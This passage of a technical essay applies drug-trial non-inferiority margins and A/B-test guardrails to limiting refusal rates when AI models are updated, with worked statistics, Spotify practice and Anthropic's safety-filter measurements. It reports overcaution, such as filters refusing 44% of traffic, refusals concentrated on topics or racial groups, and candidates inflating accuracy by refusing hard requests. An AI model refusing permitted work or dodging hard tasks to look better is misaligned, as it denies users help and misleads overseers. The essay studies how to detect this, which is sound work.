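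It can be hard to tell when a team first sees results, because engineers often watch refusal rates during training. Someone who knows that the candidate refuses about 2.5 points more often can propose a three-point margin before the official test. Spotify's software lets teams avoid this by setting shared margins for every experiment in an area of the product. If those margins are set before a candidate exists, nobody can choose them to favour it.

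A margin set before launch can still be too wide. A team that allows a ten-point margin and sticks to it will still launch models that turn many people away.

### What to write down, and who may change it

The written record should let somebody outside the team repeat the decision. For the example rule it might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of the baseline and candidate, with their system prompts |
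| Primary metric | Success given attempt, with a hoped-for gain of three points |
| Requests | Version and size of the set of answerable requests, and the grounds for removing a faulty one |
| Refusals | The definition, the detector's version, and how many replies people will label to correct it |
| Margin | Two points, or 200,000 more refusals a day, and the reasons for choosing it |
| Test | The confidence level and what counts as a pass |
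| Decision | What the team will do for each combination of results |
| People | Who approved the record, on what date, and who can grant an exception |

Teams often neglect the decision entry. Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, a guide for companies choosing experimentation software, recommends deciding before the test which combinations of results mean "ship", which mean "do not ship" and which call for a discussion with stakeholders. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* proposes launching a change if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is shown to be within its margin.

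The candidate's developers can propose the margin, since they know the product, but someone else should approve it. A sensible approver is someone who is responsible for refusals across the whole product and gains nothing from this launch. Once anyone has run the candidate on the request set, no one should change the record for that candidate. A new margin can apply from the next candidate. If the detector or anything else breaks, the team should note the fault and the repair.

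Drug companies submit their plans and results to an outside agency, which can reject them. AI companies mostly judge their own launches, so the person who approves a launch works for the same managers as the team proposing it. This makes a dated record of the margin more important, because it may be the only way to show that the margin was set before the results came in.

### The charge that the number is arbitrary

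Drug companies and their statisticians have criticized M2 on these grounds. In its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, called the choice of M2 subjective and probably often poorly understood. It proposed that passing M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final guidance gave no new definition. The FDA kept M2 and still describes it as a matter of clinical judgement.

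The team will have to judge the trade in any case, and setting a margin in advance makes it do so before it sees how attractive the gain is. Critics are right that no calculation leads to exactly two points, and a margin of 1.8 or 2.3 would be as easy to defend. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, argues in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* that the benefit comes less from the statistical test than from having to say how much of one metric the team would give up for another. A team that spends an hour debating whether to allow one point or three learns something about what it owes its users, even if it settles on two only as a compromise.

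The more serious risk is that, after a year, staff may forget that the two-point margin began as a guess and treat it as a fact about what users tolerate. Recording the reasons for the margin makes it easier to revise when there is better evidence.

### Good trades and weighted scores

A fixed limit will sometimes reject a change that would have helped users. For example, the candidate that refused 9% of requests and succeeded on 88% of those it attempted had a total success rate four percentage points higher than the baseline's.

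A weighted score can accept such a change. If the team subtracts half a point for each extra point of refusals, this candidate has a net gain of 8 − 2 = 6 points and launches. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?* also quotes Kohavi and colleagues' claim that a single metric lets a company settle its trade-offs once for many experiments. A weighted score also treats small losses more sensibly. The guardrail treats a 1.9-point rise in refusals the same as no rise, although it means 190,000 more refusals a day.

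The weights are just as open to dispute as the margin. At a weight of two, the same candidate's gain disappears (8 − 8 = 0). *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* adds that a good combined score usually takes long research and wide agreement within the company, and that a large, varied business may need several. It also warns that experimenters may struggle to understand a result that mixes many quantities.

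A weighted score can also fail to fix the original problem. With a weight of half a point and the example baseline, refusing a request still raises the score if the request had less than roughly a one-in-three chance of success. A score based on total success would avoid this but would set no limit on refusals.

Weighted scores work better when the same trade-off comes up often and the company has good evidence about how much harm each refusal does. Few AI teams are likely to have that evidence yet, and a margin with recorded exceptions is easier for teams without it to run. A candidate that breaches the margin does not launch automatically, but a named person outside the team can allow it after writing down the size of the breach, the measured benefit and the reason.

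The FDA's practice suggests how far such exceptions should go. The agency may forgive a narrow miss on M2, such as a trial that rules out losing more than 52% of the old drug's effect when the plan set the limit at 50%. It would rarely forgive a miss on M1, because the drug might then do nothing. For refusals, the reviewer could have discretion to approve a candidate that exceeds the two-point margin, but only if total success has risen. The 9% candidate would then qualify for review, and the reviewer could check which users are losing answers before deciding.

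Regulators disagree about whether a known advantage should widen the margin from the start. The FDA allows a larger M2 when the new drug has fewer serious side effects or some other benefit. The European draft does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to plan a wider margin, and considers them only once the trial has demonstrated them. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, cites dissolving scaffolds for coronary arteries as a case in which the expected benefits may not exist at all. Engineers designed the scaffolds so that patients would need anti-clotting drugs for less time and have fewer late clots. An AI team that expects its candidate to be faster should therefore keep the normal margin, measure the speed, and put the result in the request for an exception.

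Exceptions to guardrail limits can become routine. InfoQ (2021) reports that reviewers at Airbnb eventually stop only about a fifth of the experiments that the guardrails flag. A high approval rate may mean that the limits are too strict or that the reviewers are too lenient, and a team can tell which only if it has a record of why each exception was approved.

### Margins that are too tight or too loose

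Spotify warns that teams that set margins before they are ready tend to make them so loose that every launch passes or so tight that they block harmless changes. It advises beginners to start with an inferiority test, which needs no margin and raises an alarm only when the data show that a metric has worsened. Teams can set margins once they know how much their metrics normally vary. Schultzberg reports that almost all teams at Spotify switch to tests with margins within a year.

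A team with a new AI product could use the same approach. During the first few launches, it would record every change in the refusal rate and block a launch only if the rise was both clear and large. A small test could miss real harm, so this stage should be short.

Loose margins seem to be common in medicine, despite the regulators. To estimate how well their 174 trials protected patients from worse treatments, Gladstone and Vach simulated each trial 10,000 times, keeping its size and margin but drawing the new treatment's true effect at random from an assumed range. In their middle scenario, 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse than the old one. Of those that passed as "non-inferior", an average of 52% were worse.

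These figures depend on the assumed range of effects. In the optimistic scenario, half of all new treatments were worse, as were 36% of those that passed. Either way, if many changes in AI launches raise refusals a little, a margin will let most of the small rises through.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* describes a partial remedy. Spotify also runs an inferiority test on every guardrail metric. Suppose the data show that refusals rose by 1.1 to 1.9 points, which is within the margin but still worse than the baseline. The second test alerts the team to the increase, which is especially useful when the margin was too generous.

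### Ten launches at plus two

Even a well-chosen margin limits the regression from only one launch at a time. If the margin is two points and each of ten launches uses all of it, a refusal rate that starts at 5% ends at 25%, though every candidate passed. At 10 million requests a day, that is 2 million more daily refusals. A relative margin is worse because it compounds. At 40% per launch, the rate can reach 74% after eight launches.

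Ten rises in a row would be unlikely if changes raised and lowered refusals equally often. But selecting changes by their success rate on attempted tasks favours those that increase refusals, so the refusal rate will tend to drift upwards.

Medical researchers call it "bio-creep" when a slightly worse drug passes its trial and becomes the standard treatment, so that the next drug only has to be nearly as good as that one. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on trials of migraine drugs, proposes basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's placebo trials, so that a small loss in each generation can't go unnoticed.

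For AI models, the equivalent is a fixed reference model, an old version that the team keeps and tests every candidate against, along with the current baseline. The team might allow a refusal rate up to two percentage points above the baseline's and three above the reference's. If the reference is also the first baseline and refuses 5% of requests, the first launch can raise the rate to 7% and the second to 8%, but later launches can't raise it further. The baseline limit is still necessary because a launch might cut refusals to 2%. The next candidate could then refuse 8% and still meet the reference limit, but the baseline limit would cap it at 4%.

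A ceiling of 8% may take less work, but it can replace the margin only while the request set and the detector stay the same. A new detector can change the measured rate by several points even though no model has changed, which makes the old ceiling stricter or looser than before. The comparison stays fair if the team reruns the reference model under the new conditions.

The team will eventually have to replace the reference. Users' requests change, and a model from several years ago may refuse or attempt things for reasons that no longer apply. The company may also lose the ability to run it. The team should make the replacement a separate decision, on a date that doesn't depend on any launch, and record how much refusals have risen since the old reference was new. If the team instead adopts the latest model as the reference after each launch, the second limit has no effect.

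## Testing whether a change stays within the margin

A measured refusal rate varies from one sample of requests to the next, so a candidate can land inside the allowed margin by luck. Suppose the allowed margin is two percentage points, and the measured refusal rate rises 1.2 points, from 5% for the baseline to 6.2% for the candidate. Whether the candidate should pass depends on how many requests the team tested, and on whether the team requires evidence that refusals have risen to fail it or evidence that any rise is smaller than two points to pass it.

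### Two tests with opposite starting points

Let d be the true rise in the refusal rate, meaning the rise the team would measure if it could test unlimited requests. Inferiority and non-inferiority tests start from different assumptions about d, and the team rejects the starting assumption if the result is significant.

| Test | Starting assumption | A significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inferiority | d is zero or less | Refusals have risen |
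| Non-inferiority | d is two points or more | Any rise is below two points |

At a 5% significance level, the inferiority test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time when refusals have not risen. The non-inferiority test passes a candidate at most 5% of the time when the true rise in refusals is two points or more.

Under an inferiority test, a candidate passes unless the data show harm, and a small sample often fails to show it. With 300 requests per model, a candidate whose true refusal rate is four points above the baseline's, twice the margin, passes an inferiority test about 39% of the time and a non-inferiority test less than 1% of the time. But at that sample size, even a candidate that refuses no more often than the baseline passes the non-inferiority test only about 30% of the time. A team that wants to launch therefore has a reason to test more requests under a non-inferiority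 test and fewer under an inferiority test.

Spotify's experimentation lesson *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins* describes the weakness of the inferiority test: "Non-significant doesn't mean neutral."

### One candidate, three sample sizes

A team can read both tests off one confidence interval. With n requests per model, a baseline rate p₀ and a candidate rate p₁, the interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.645 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

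The square root is the standard error of the measured rise. The factor 1.645 leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so this is a 90% interval. The inferiority test raises an alarm if the lower limit is above zero. The non-inferiority test passes the candidate if the upper limit is below the margin. *Non-inferiority trials*, an article for doctors, describes the upper limit as the worst result for the new treatment that the data's imprecision still allows.

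The table applies the formula to the same two refusal rates, 5% and 6.2%, at three sample sizes.

| Requests per model | Refusals, baseline and candidate | Interval for the rise, in points | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 and 62 | −0.5 to 2.9 | No alarm | Fails |
| 2,000 | 100 and 124 | 0.0 to 2.4 | Alarm, barely | Fails |
| 10,000 | 500 and 620 | 0.7 to 1.7 | Alarm | Passes |

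With 1,000 requests per model, a team that used only the inferiority test would launch, although refusals might have risen by nearly three points. With 2,000, the lower limit is barely above zero, and the test would not have detected a rise if the candidate had refused one fewer request. The candidate fails the non-inferiority test even though the estimate of 1.2 points is well inside the margin, because the data are also consistent with a rise of 2.4 points. The team has not yet ruled out a rise larger than the margin, but the failure doesn't show that one occurred. The team needs about 4,500 requests per model for an estimate of 1.2 points to pass.

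The significance level can also change the verdict. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, report that European and American drug regulators generally recommend a 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. At 10,000 requests, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 1.8 points, and the candidate still passes. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, reviewed 163 medical trials and found that about a third had used a looser level. When they recalculated the results with 95% intervals, five conclusions changed, all becoming less favorable to the new treatment.

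These intervals account only for the random error from sampling requests. If the refusal detector misses some refusals, the whole interval will usually be too low, and sampling more requests won't correct it.

### Inside the margin and still worse

At 10,000 requests, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test even though it is demonstrably worse than the baseline. Both results can hold because a true rise of about one point is greater than zero but less than the two-point margin.

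Cuzick and Sasieni describe a similar result in a breast cancer trial, TARGIT-A, which compared a dose of radiotherapy given during surgery with the conventional course of external radiotherapy. The margin allowed the five-year local recurrence rate to be up to 2.5 percentage points higher with the new treatment. The difference was 1.21 points, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 2.09, so the new treatment was non-inferior, even though it led to more than twice as many recurrences, 24 against 11. With longer follow-up the difference grew to 3.19 points, which is a reason to keep measuring a guardrail after launch.

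Such results are uncommon in medicine. Among the 182 comparisons Aberegg and colleagues reviewed, three new treatments were non-inferior and also significantly worse. Another 15 were significantly worse but inconclusive under the standard reporting guidelines, like the candidate at 2,000 requests. Aberegg and colleagues object that this language hides evidence against new treatments. They would call the old treatment superior whenever it is significantly better, however small the difference.

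Spotify's publications disagree about whether to launch a change that makes a metric worse but stays within the margin. In Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*, a change slows page loading by 20 milliseconds, with an interval from 5 to 35 and a margin of 50, and the page concludes that the team can ship. Spotify's lesson on guardrail metrics concludes that a feature is not safe to launch if a metric has deteriorated relative to zero, even when it is inside its margin.

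The stricter answer is also the one in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, which sets out the full rule that Spotify uses. The company recommends launching a change if and only if

- at least one success metric is significantly better
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior
- no success metric, guardrail metric or other monitored metric is significantly worse
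- no check on the quality of the experiment has failed.

A success metric is one the change is meant to improve, so the example rule has one success metric, the primary metric. The quality checks look for faults such as a sample ratio mismatch, where the two groups differ in size by more than random assignment would explain. The candidate at 10,000 requests meets the second condition but fails the third, so Spotify would not recommend launching it.

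The second and third conditions seldom conflict in an experiment of the planned size. With about 1,470 requests per model, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test only if its measured rise is below roughly 0.7 points, and the inferiority test raises an alarm only if the rise is above roughly 1.3 points, so no result can do both. Above about 2,600 requests per model, some results do both, and the range of such results widens as the sample grows.

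The third condition helps when a margin is too generous, but if it blocks changes automatically, it will block smaller and smaller rises as the team collects more data. A measured rise of about half a point is enough to trigger it with 10,000 requests per model, and 0.16 points is enough with 100,000. A team that had agreed to tolerate a rise of up to two points would have changes blocked for much smaller rises, and it could avoid this by collecting less data.

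The example team would do better to respond to the alarm by checking what the candidate gained in exchange for the extra refusals. If success given attempt also rose from 80% to 83%, total success went from 76% to 77.9%, and the launch is easy to defend. If it rose only to 81%, total success stayed at 76%, and users got no more right answers than before. The team should also read the newly refused requests, since it may be able to fix some of them easily, and record the 1.2-point rise in refusals so that later launches don't add to it unnoticed. It should write this procedure into the launch record before the test. Otherwise people will cite either the non-inferiority test or the alarm, depending on whether they like the candidate.

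### How many requests the team needs

The power of a test is the chance that it gives a significant result when the team hopes it will. For a non-inferiority test, this means the chance that an acceptable candidate passes. If Δ is the margin and d is the rise that the team expects, the number of requests per model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (Δ − d)²

The significance level determines z₁, which is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. The power determines z₂, which is 0.842 for 80% power.

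If both models truly refuse 5% of requests, the bracketed term is 0.095. A two-point margin then requires 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.02², or about 1,470 requests per model. A one-point margin requires about 5,870, and a half-point margin about 23,500. Halving the margin quadruples the number of requests needed because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

Assuming no true difference is often too optimistic. A team that selects candidates by their success rate on attempted tasks should expect some rise in refusals, and the required sample size grows steeply as the expected rise approaches the margin.

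| True rise | Requests per model for a two-point margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1,470 |
| 0.5 points | 2,730 |
| 1 point | 6,420 |
| 1.2 points | 10,200 |
| 1.5 points | 26,800 |

If the team tests 1,470 requests and the true rise is one point, the candidate passes only about a third of the time. The team may then conclude that the guardrail is unreasonable, when the test was too small to reliably pass a candidate with that rise. The team should base the sample size on the largest rise it would be glad to launch with, not the rise it hopes for.

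The two-condition launch rule also needs more requests than the table lists, because a good candidate must pass tests on both the primary metric and refusals. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a good candidate passes both only 64% of the time. To guarantee 80% overall, the team can give each test 90% power, which raises the refusal test's requirement from 1,470 to about 2,030 requests.

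### The same requests for both models

The calculations so far assume that each model gets its own random sample of requests. In an offline test, the team can instead send the same stored requests to both models and compare the replies in pairs. Both models handle most requests the same way, and those requests add nothing to the uncertainty about the difference between the models.

Suppose the team sends 2,000 stored requests to both models, with these results:

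| | Candidate refuses | Candidate attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline refuses | 90 | 10 |
| Baseline attempts | 34 | 1,866 |

The baseline refuses 100 requests and the candidate 124, as before. But the models disagree on only 44 requests. If b is the share that only the candidate refuses (1.7%) and c is the share that only the baseline refuses (0.5%), the standard error of the rise is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

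This gives 0.33 points instead of 0.73, and the interval is about 0.7 to 1.7 points. The candidate passes with 2,000 requests, and the interval is about as narrow as with 10,000 separate requests for each model. If the models disagree on 2% of requests, equally often in each direction, a paired test of a half-point margin would need about 4,950 requests instead of 23,500 per model.

The saving depends on how often the models disagree. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models request by request, warns that a model's results can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models. If a model refuses a request on one run and answers it on the next, some of the disagreement between baseline and candidate is noise. The team can reduce this noise by running each request several times and averaging the results.

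*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, used a pre-registered margin of two points, on the grounds that this is the smallest margin a paired comparison on 2,000 items can test. That looks too pessimistic, because 2,000 items would be enough for a margin of about 0.8 points if the two methods disagreed on 2% of them. The audit based its margin on the precision of the test rather than on potential harm, and it advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

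### Live trials and early looks

In an A/B test, different users get different models, so the team can't pair the requests. Requests from one user also tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks ten questions about pharmacology may get ten refusals, and the team learns less from these than it would from refusals to ten different people.

If each user sends m requests and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the interval for 10,000 requests per model widens from 0.7–1.7 points to 0.5–1.9. At a correlation of 0.2, the upper limit reaches 2.1 and the candidate fails. Stored requests can also be clustered, for example when several belong to one conversation. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test that accounts for these clusters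 and for both models answering the same requests.

People also check live results as they arrive. A candidate whose true rise is exactly two points has a 5% chance of passing one planned non-inferiority test. If the team tests after each tenth of the data and launches at the first pass, the chance is about 17%, because random error can push the upper limit below the margin in any of the ten tests. The chance also rises offline if a candidate fails on 2,000 requests and the team keeps adding more until it passes. After a failure, the team should plan a new test of fixed size on fresh requests.

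Teams want to be able to stop a candidate that refuses half of all requests without waiting two weeks for the experiment to end. Spotify handles this by checking for worsening throughout the experiment, using sequential tests that keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over all the checks. It runs the non-inferiority test only once, at the end.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* measured the effect of adding early checks for worsening, using a million simulated experiments per setting. Harmless changes passed the guardrail 80.1% of the time without the early checks and 79.3% of the time with 100 of them. The repeated checks lose some sensitivity, and they caught 73% of cases in which the metric had truly worsened by the full margin.

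### Ten guardrails and one decision

A team may want guardrails on wrong answers, response time and cost as well as refusals. Running many tests usually requires a stricter significance level, because each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Guardrails don't need the stricter level if the launch requires all of them to pass.

Suppose a candidate's true rise in refusals is two points. It must pass the refusal test to launch, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing. Adding nine other guardrails can't raise its chance of launching, because it must still pass the refusal test. Success metrics are different under Spotify's rule, because one significant improvement is enough. With five success metrics, each must be tested at a 1% level to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

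Statisticians call the all-must-pass arrangement an intersection-union test. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses one to check that a model does not fall more than a set tolerance below any of several simpler ones, and makes no correction for the number of comparisons. A correction does matter in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which tests separately for each model size whether a compressed version solves nearly as many coding tasks as the top version. Each size is a separate claim, so each adds another chance of a false claim. After a correction, two of the three sizes with reported results narrowly miss the 5% level (p = 0.051). The paper discloses that its three-point margin was chosen after seeing the data, and reports that any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points would give the same verdicts.

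Adding guardrails makes a team more likely to block a good candidate. If ten guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%, so the team would block about nine out of ten harmless changes.

The remedy is to give each test more power. If β is the acceptable chance of blocking a good change and G is the number of guardrails, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* limits each test's chance of wrongly failing a good change to β/(G + 1), where the extra one is for the success metrics. With β at 20% and ten guardrails, each test needs 98.2% power, and the refusal test needs about 3,320 requests per model instead of 1,470. Spotify's full rule needs slightly more, because the tests for worsening and for quality can also block a good change by chance.

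Spotify's glossary page on non-inferiority tests recommends the same adjustment but explains it wrongly, describing a false negative as missing a real regression and shipping it. In a non-inferiority test, a false negative means failing to confirm that a safe change is safe. The extra power makes that error less likely, while the significance level limits the chance of shipping a harmful change.

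The paper tests the full rule in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails, two other monitored metrics and two quality checks. It runs each setting 100,000 times, with a target of at most 5% false launches and at least 80% power. The table gives the share of changes that launched. Each range covers four patterns of correlation between the metrics.

| What is true | No correction | Stricter significance only | Full correction |
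|---|---|---|---|
| Success metrics improve, guardrails don't move | 21–62% | 27–76% | 84–95% |
| Nothing moves | 1.6–11.3% | 0.4–3.6% | 1.1–4.5% |
| No success metric improves, every guardrail worsens by its full margin | 0–3.2% | 0–1.4% | 0–1.4% |

Without any correction, a team could launch useless changes more than twice as often as it intended and still block most of the good ones. The usual remedy, a stricter significance level, fixes only the first problem. The full correction meets both targets in every pattern, but its sample size is based on the worst pattern, so a team whose metrics move together will test more requests than it needs.

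The paper reports that experimenters hesitate to add guardrails that would require a very large sample. If they leave a metric out but still look at it when deciding whether to launch, they take the same risk without measuring it.

### A rise of 0.38 points at Anthropic

Anthropic's work on safety filters shows how little "not significantly higher" can settle. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that screen requests to Claude, and its replies, for dangerous scientific content. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For a later version, aimed at chemical weapons, they measured refusals on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from free and paying users. The baseline was the same Claude model without the filters. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. (The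 text gives only the rise. The baseline's own rate appears in a chart.)

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper, adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. This means that an inferiority test did not detect a worsening. How large a rise the data still allowed depends on the baseline rate. If the unfiltered model refused between 1% and 5% of conversations, the upper limit of a 95% interval for two separate samples of 5,000 would be between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. The filters would then easily have met a two-point margin but failed a half-point one.

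The lack of significance may also come from the method. Anthropic calculated error bars separately for each refusal rate, but filters of this kind can only add refusals to those the model already makes. If both systems handled the same 5,000 conversations, as the description suggests, all 19 changes were in the same direction, and chance is not a plausible explanation. A paired 95% interval for the increase would run from about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. In that case, the increase was real, and the only open question was whether it was acceptable.

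Sharma and colleagues had set limits when they tuned the filters. One allowed at most a 0.5-point increase in false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The 0.38-point rise was measured on different conversations, so that limit did not formally apply. If it had, the estimate would have been within the limit, but the upper end of the interval would have exceeded it. A team would need about 16,000 paired conversations to show with 80% power that a true rise of 0.38 points is below 0.5 points.

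The effect on chemistry was also larger than the average. On 1,000 chemistry questions from WildChat, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. On the chemistry part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the false-positive rate was 26%.

Sharma and colleagues considered the overall burden small enough for practical use. But eleven months later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which shared several authors with the earlier paper, said that the 0.38% refusal rate, together with the computing overhead, had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. The significance test could not have settled whether the increase in refusals was acceptable. At 10 million conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points means 38,000 extra refusals, whether or not a sample of 5,000 can detect it.

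Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which the filters run on live traffic without affecting what users see. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports as an 87% drop from the original system.

That comparison mixes several changes. The first figure counts conversations and the second counts queries, and the two systems screened for different content, for different models, about a year apart. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% on production traffic for their own version of the previous generation's design. Against that baseline, the drop is about 32%. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

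## How a change can pass the guardrail and still be worse

A team can follow the example rule exactly, with a sensible margin and plenty of requests, and still launch a candidate that serves users worse. The examples below use the same baseline, which refuses 5% of requests and gets 80% of its attempts right. Unless stated otherwise, they treat measured rates as the true rates.

### A small rise that falls on a few people

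Suppose 5% of requests are about pharmacology. The candidate refuses 45% of these, up from 5%, and treats all other requests as the baseline did. Out of 10,000 requests, refusals rise from 500 to 700, or from 5% to 7%, so the candidate passes even though it now refuses nearly half of pharmacology requests. If the baseline would have answered half of the newly refused requests correctly, the primary metric also rises by 0.6 points without any improvement in the answers. A non-inferiority test allows a smaller increase, but the 1.2-point rise that passed with 10,000 requests would still be a 24-point rise in pharmacology if all of it occurred there.

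Real refusals cluster by topic, as Fable 5's did in biology and cybersecurity. They can also cluster by the people a request concerns. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that interpret images, measured how often six models declined to describe a person in a picture. Qwen2-VL declined for 50.8% of pictures of Asian people and 35.4% of pictures of Black people. Four of the other models declined for no more than 2.2% of pictures of any group.

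To catch losses concentrated in one kind of request, the team should set a margin for each slice as well as for the whole set. It has to define the slices before it sees the candidate's results, or somebody could choose slices that hide the losses. Slices by subject are easy to define in advance, but slices by difficulty take more care. The team can run the baseline five times on every stored request, with an instruction to answer even when unsure, and label a request "hard" if the baseline gets at most two of the five right. It should then compare the models on fresh runs. Some requests will be labeled hard only because the baseline was unlucky, so reusing the labeling runs would understate the baseline's accuracy on the hard slice and make any candidate look better by comparison.

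Difficulty labels will miss some of the harm. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether an old model's low confidence, a rough measure of difficulty, predicted which of its correct answers its successor would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a programming test. The study covered errors, not refusals, but its findings suggest breaking results down by subject as well as difficulty.

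Slices cost requests. The table assumes ten independent slices, a true refusal rate of 5% under both models, and separate samples for each model.

| Margin in each slice | Power of each test | Requests per slice | Requests in all | Harmless candidate passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 80% | 1,470 | 14,700 | 11% |
| Two points | 98.2% | 3,320 | 33,200 | 83% |
| Five points | 98.2% | 530 | 5,300 | 83% |

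The last row is probably the best trade-off. A five-point margin in each slice, together with the two-point margin overall, would easily catch the 40-point rise in pharmacology. Keeping the overall margin adds only about 2% to these numbers. The team must sample small slices at a higher rate than they occur in traffic, because otherwise it would need 10,600 requests to collect 530 about pharmacology. It can weight the slices by their true shares of traffic when it calculates the overall rate.

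The pass rates in the table reflect how often the rule blocks good candidates by chance. When every guardrail must pass, more statistical power reduces these errors, but a stricter significance level does not.

Schultzberg (2026) argues in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* that wrongly passing a guardrail is harmless when a success metric has truly improved, because launching is then the right decision. This argument doesn't hold for refusals. A model's success rate on the tasks it attempts can truly improve because it refuses more tasks, so wrongly passing a guardrail on refusals can still do harm.

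Inferiority tests need a stricter significance level if an alarm stops a trial. With ten slices tested at 5% each, a harmless candidate sets off at least one alarm 40% of the time. Testing each at 0.5% lowers this to about 5%.

A margin relative to the baseline also lets any unfairness in the baseline continue. If a company used Qwen2-VL as its baseline, which has a 15-point gap between groups, a candidate with the same gap would pass every slice. A company that wants to close such a gap needs to limit the gap itself.

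### Refusing hard requests and answering easy ones

The net change in refusals can also hide new ones if the candidate answers requests that the baseline refused. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the baseline refuses 50, gets 760 right and gets 190 wrong. The candidate refuses 50 hard requests that the baseline attempted, including 20 that the baseline got right. It also answers 30 easy requests that the baseline refused, and gets 27 right. The two models give the same responses to all other requests. Refusals therefore rise from 50 to 70, an increase of exactly two percentage points.

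The candidate gets 767 of its 930 attempts right, or 82.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. By the earlier bound, a two-point rise in refusals can add at most 1.7 points to this baseline's score, so the team would conclude that the other 0.8 points reflect skill. None of it does. The bound assumed that the candidate refuses everything the baseline refused. Without that assumption, let m₁ be the share of requests newly refused and q₁ the success rate they would have had, and let m₂ and q₂ be the same quantities for requests newly answered. For two models of equal skill,

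gain = [m₁(a − q₁) + m₂(q₂ − a)] / (1 − r − m₁ + m₂)

Both terms can be positive because the candidate drops harder-than-average requests and adds easier ones. In the extreme case, where q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1, the gain is 4.9 points, almost three times the old bound, with the same net rise in refusals.

A table of what happened to each request under both models exposes the swap:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Candidate refuses |
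|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right (760) | 740 | 0 | 20 |
| Baseline wrong (190) | 0 | 160 | 30 |
| Baseline refuses (50) | 27 | 3 | 20 |

Both models attempted 900 requests and each got 740 right, so the candidate is no more skilled. With the candidate, users lose 20 right answers to hard requests and gain 27 to easy ones, so total success rises from 76% to 76.7%. But users are worse off if a right answer to a hard request is worth more than 1.35 times as much as one to an easy request. That seems likely when people can easily find the easy answers elsewhere.

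Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, measured this kind of offsetting in refusals. They asked three models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image. Adding an instruction about unsafe requests lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by only 1.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the model switched from answering to refusing on 6.3% of the questions, and from refusing to answering on 7.9%. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether a model refused on 14% to 24% of questions.

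A new model can score higher overall while getting many questions wrong that the old model got right, because its new correct answers offset its new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls each of these new errors a negative flip. When Sheng and Lu compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. But Qwen3 got 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong, and got about 428 others right that Qwen2.5 had missed. The models had to answer without working through the question, so many of these flips were probably due to guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

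The team can limit the share of requests that are newly refused, whatever the net change in refusals. A limit of 3% would reject the candidate above, which newly refused 5%. Because results differ between runs, the team should first run the baseline twice and measure the share of requests that move from answer to refusal with no change to the model. The limit has to be higher than that share.

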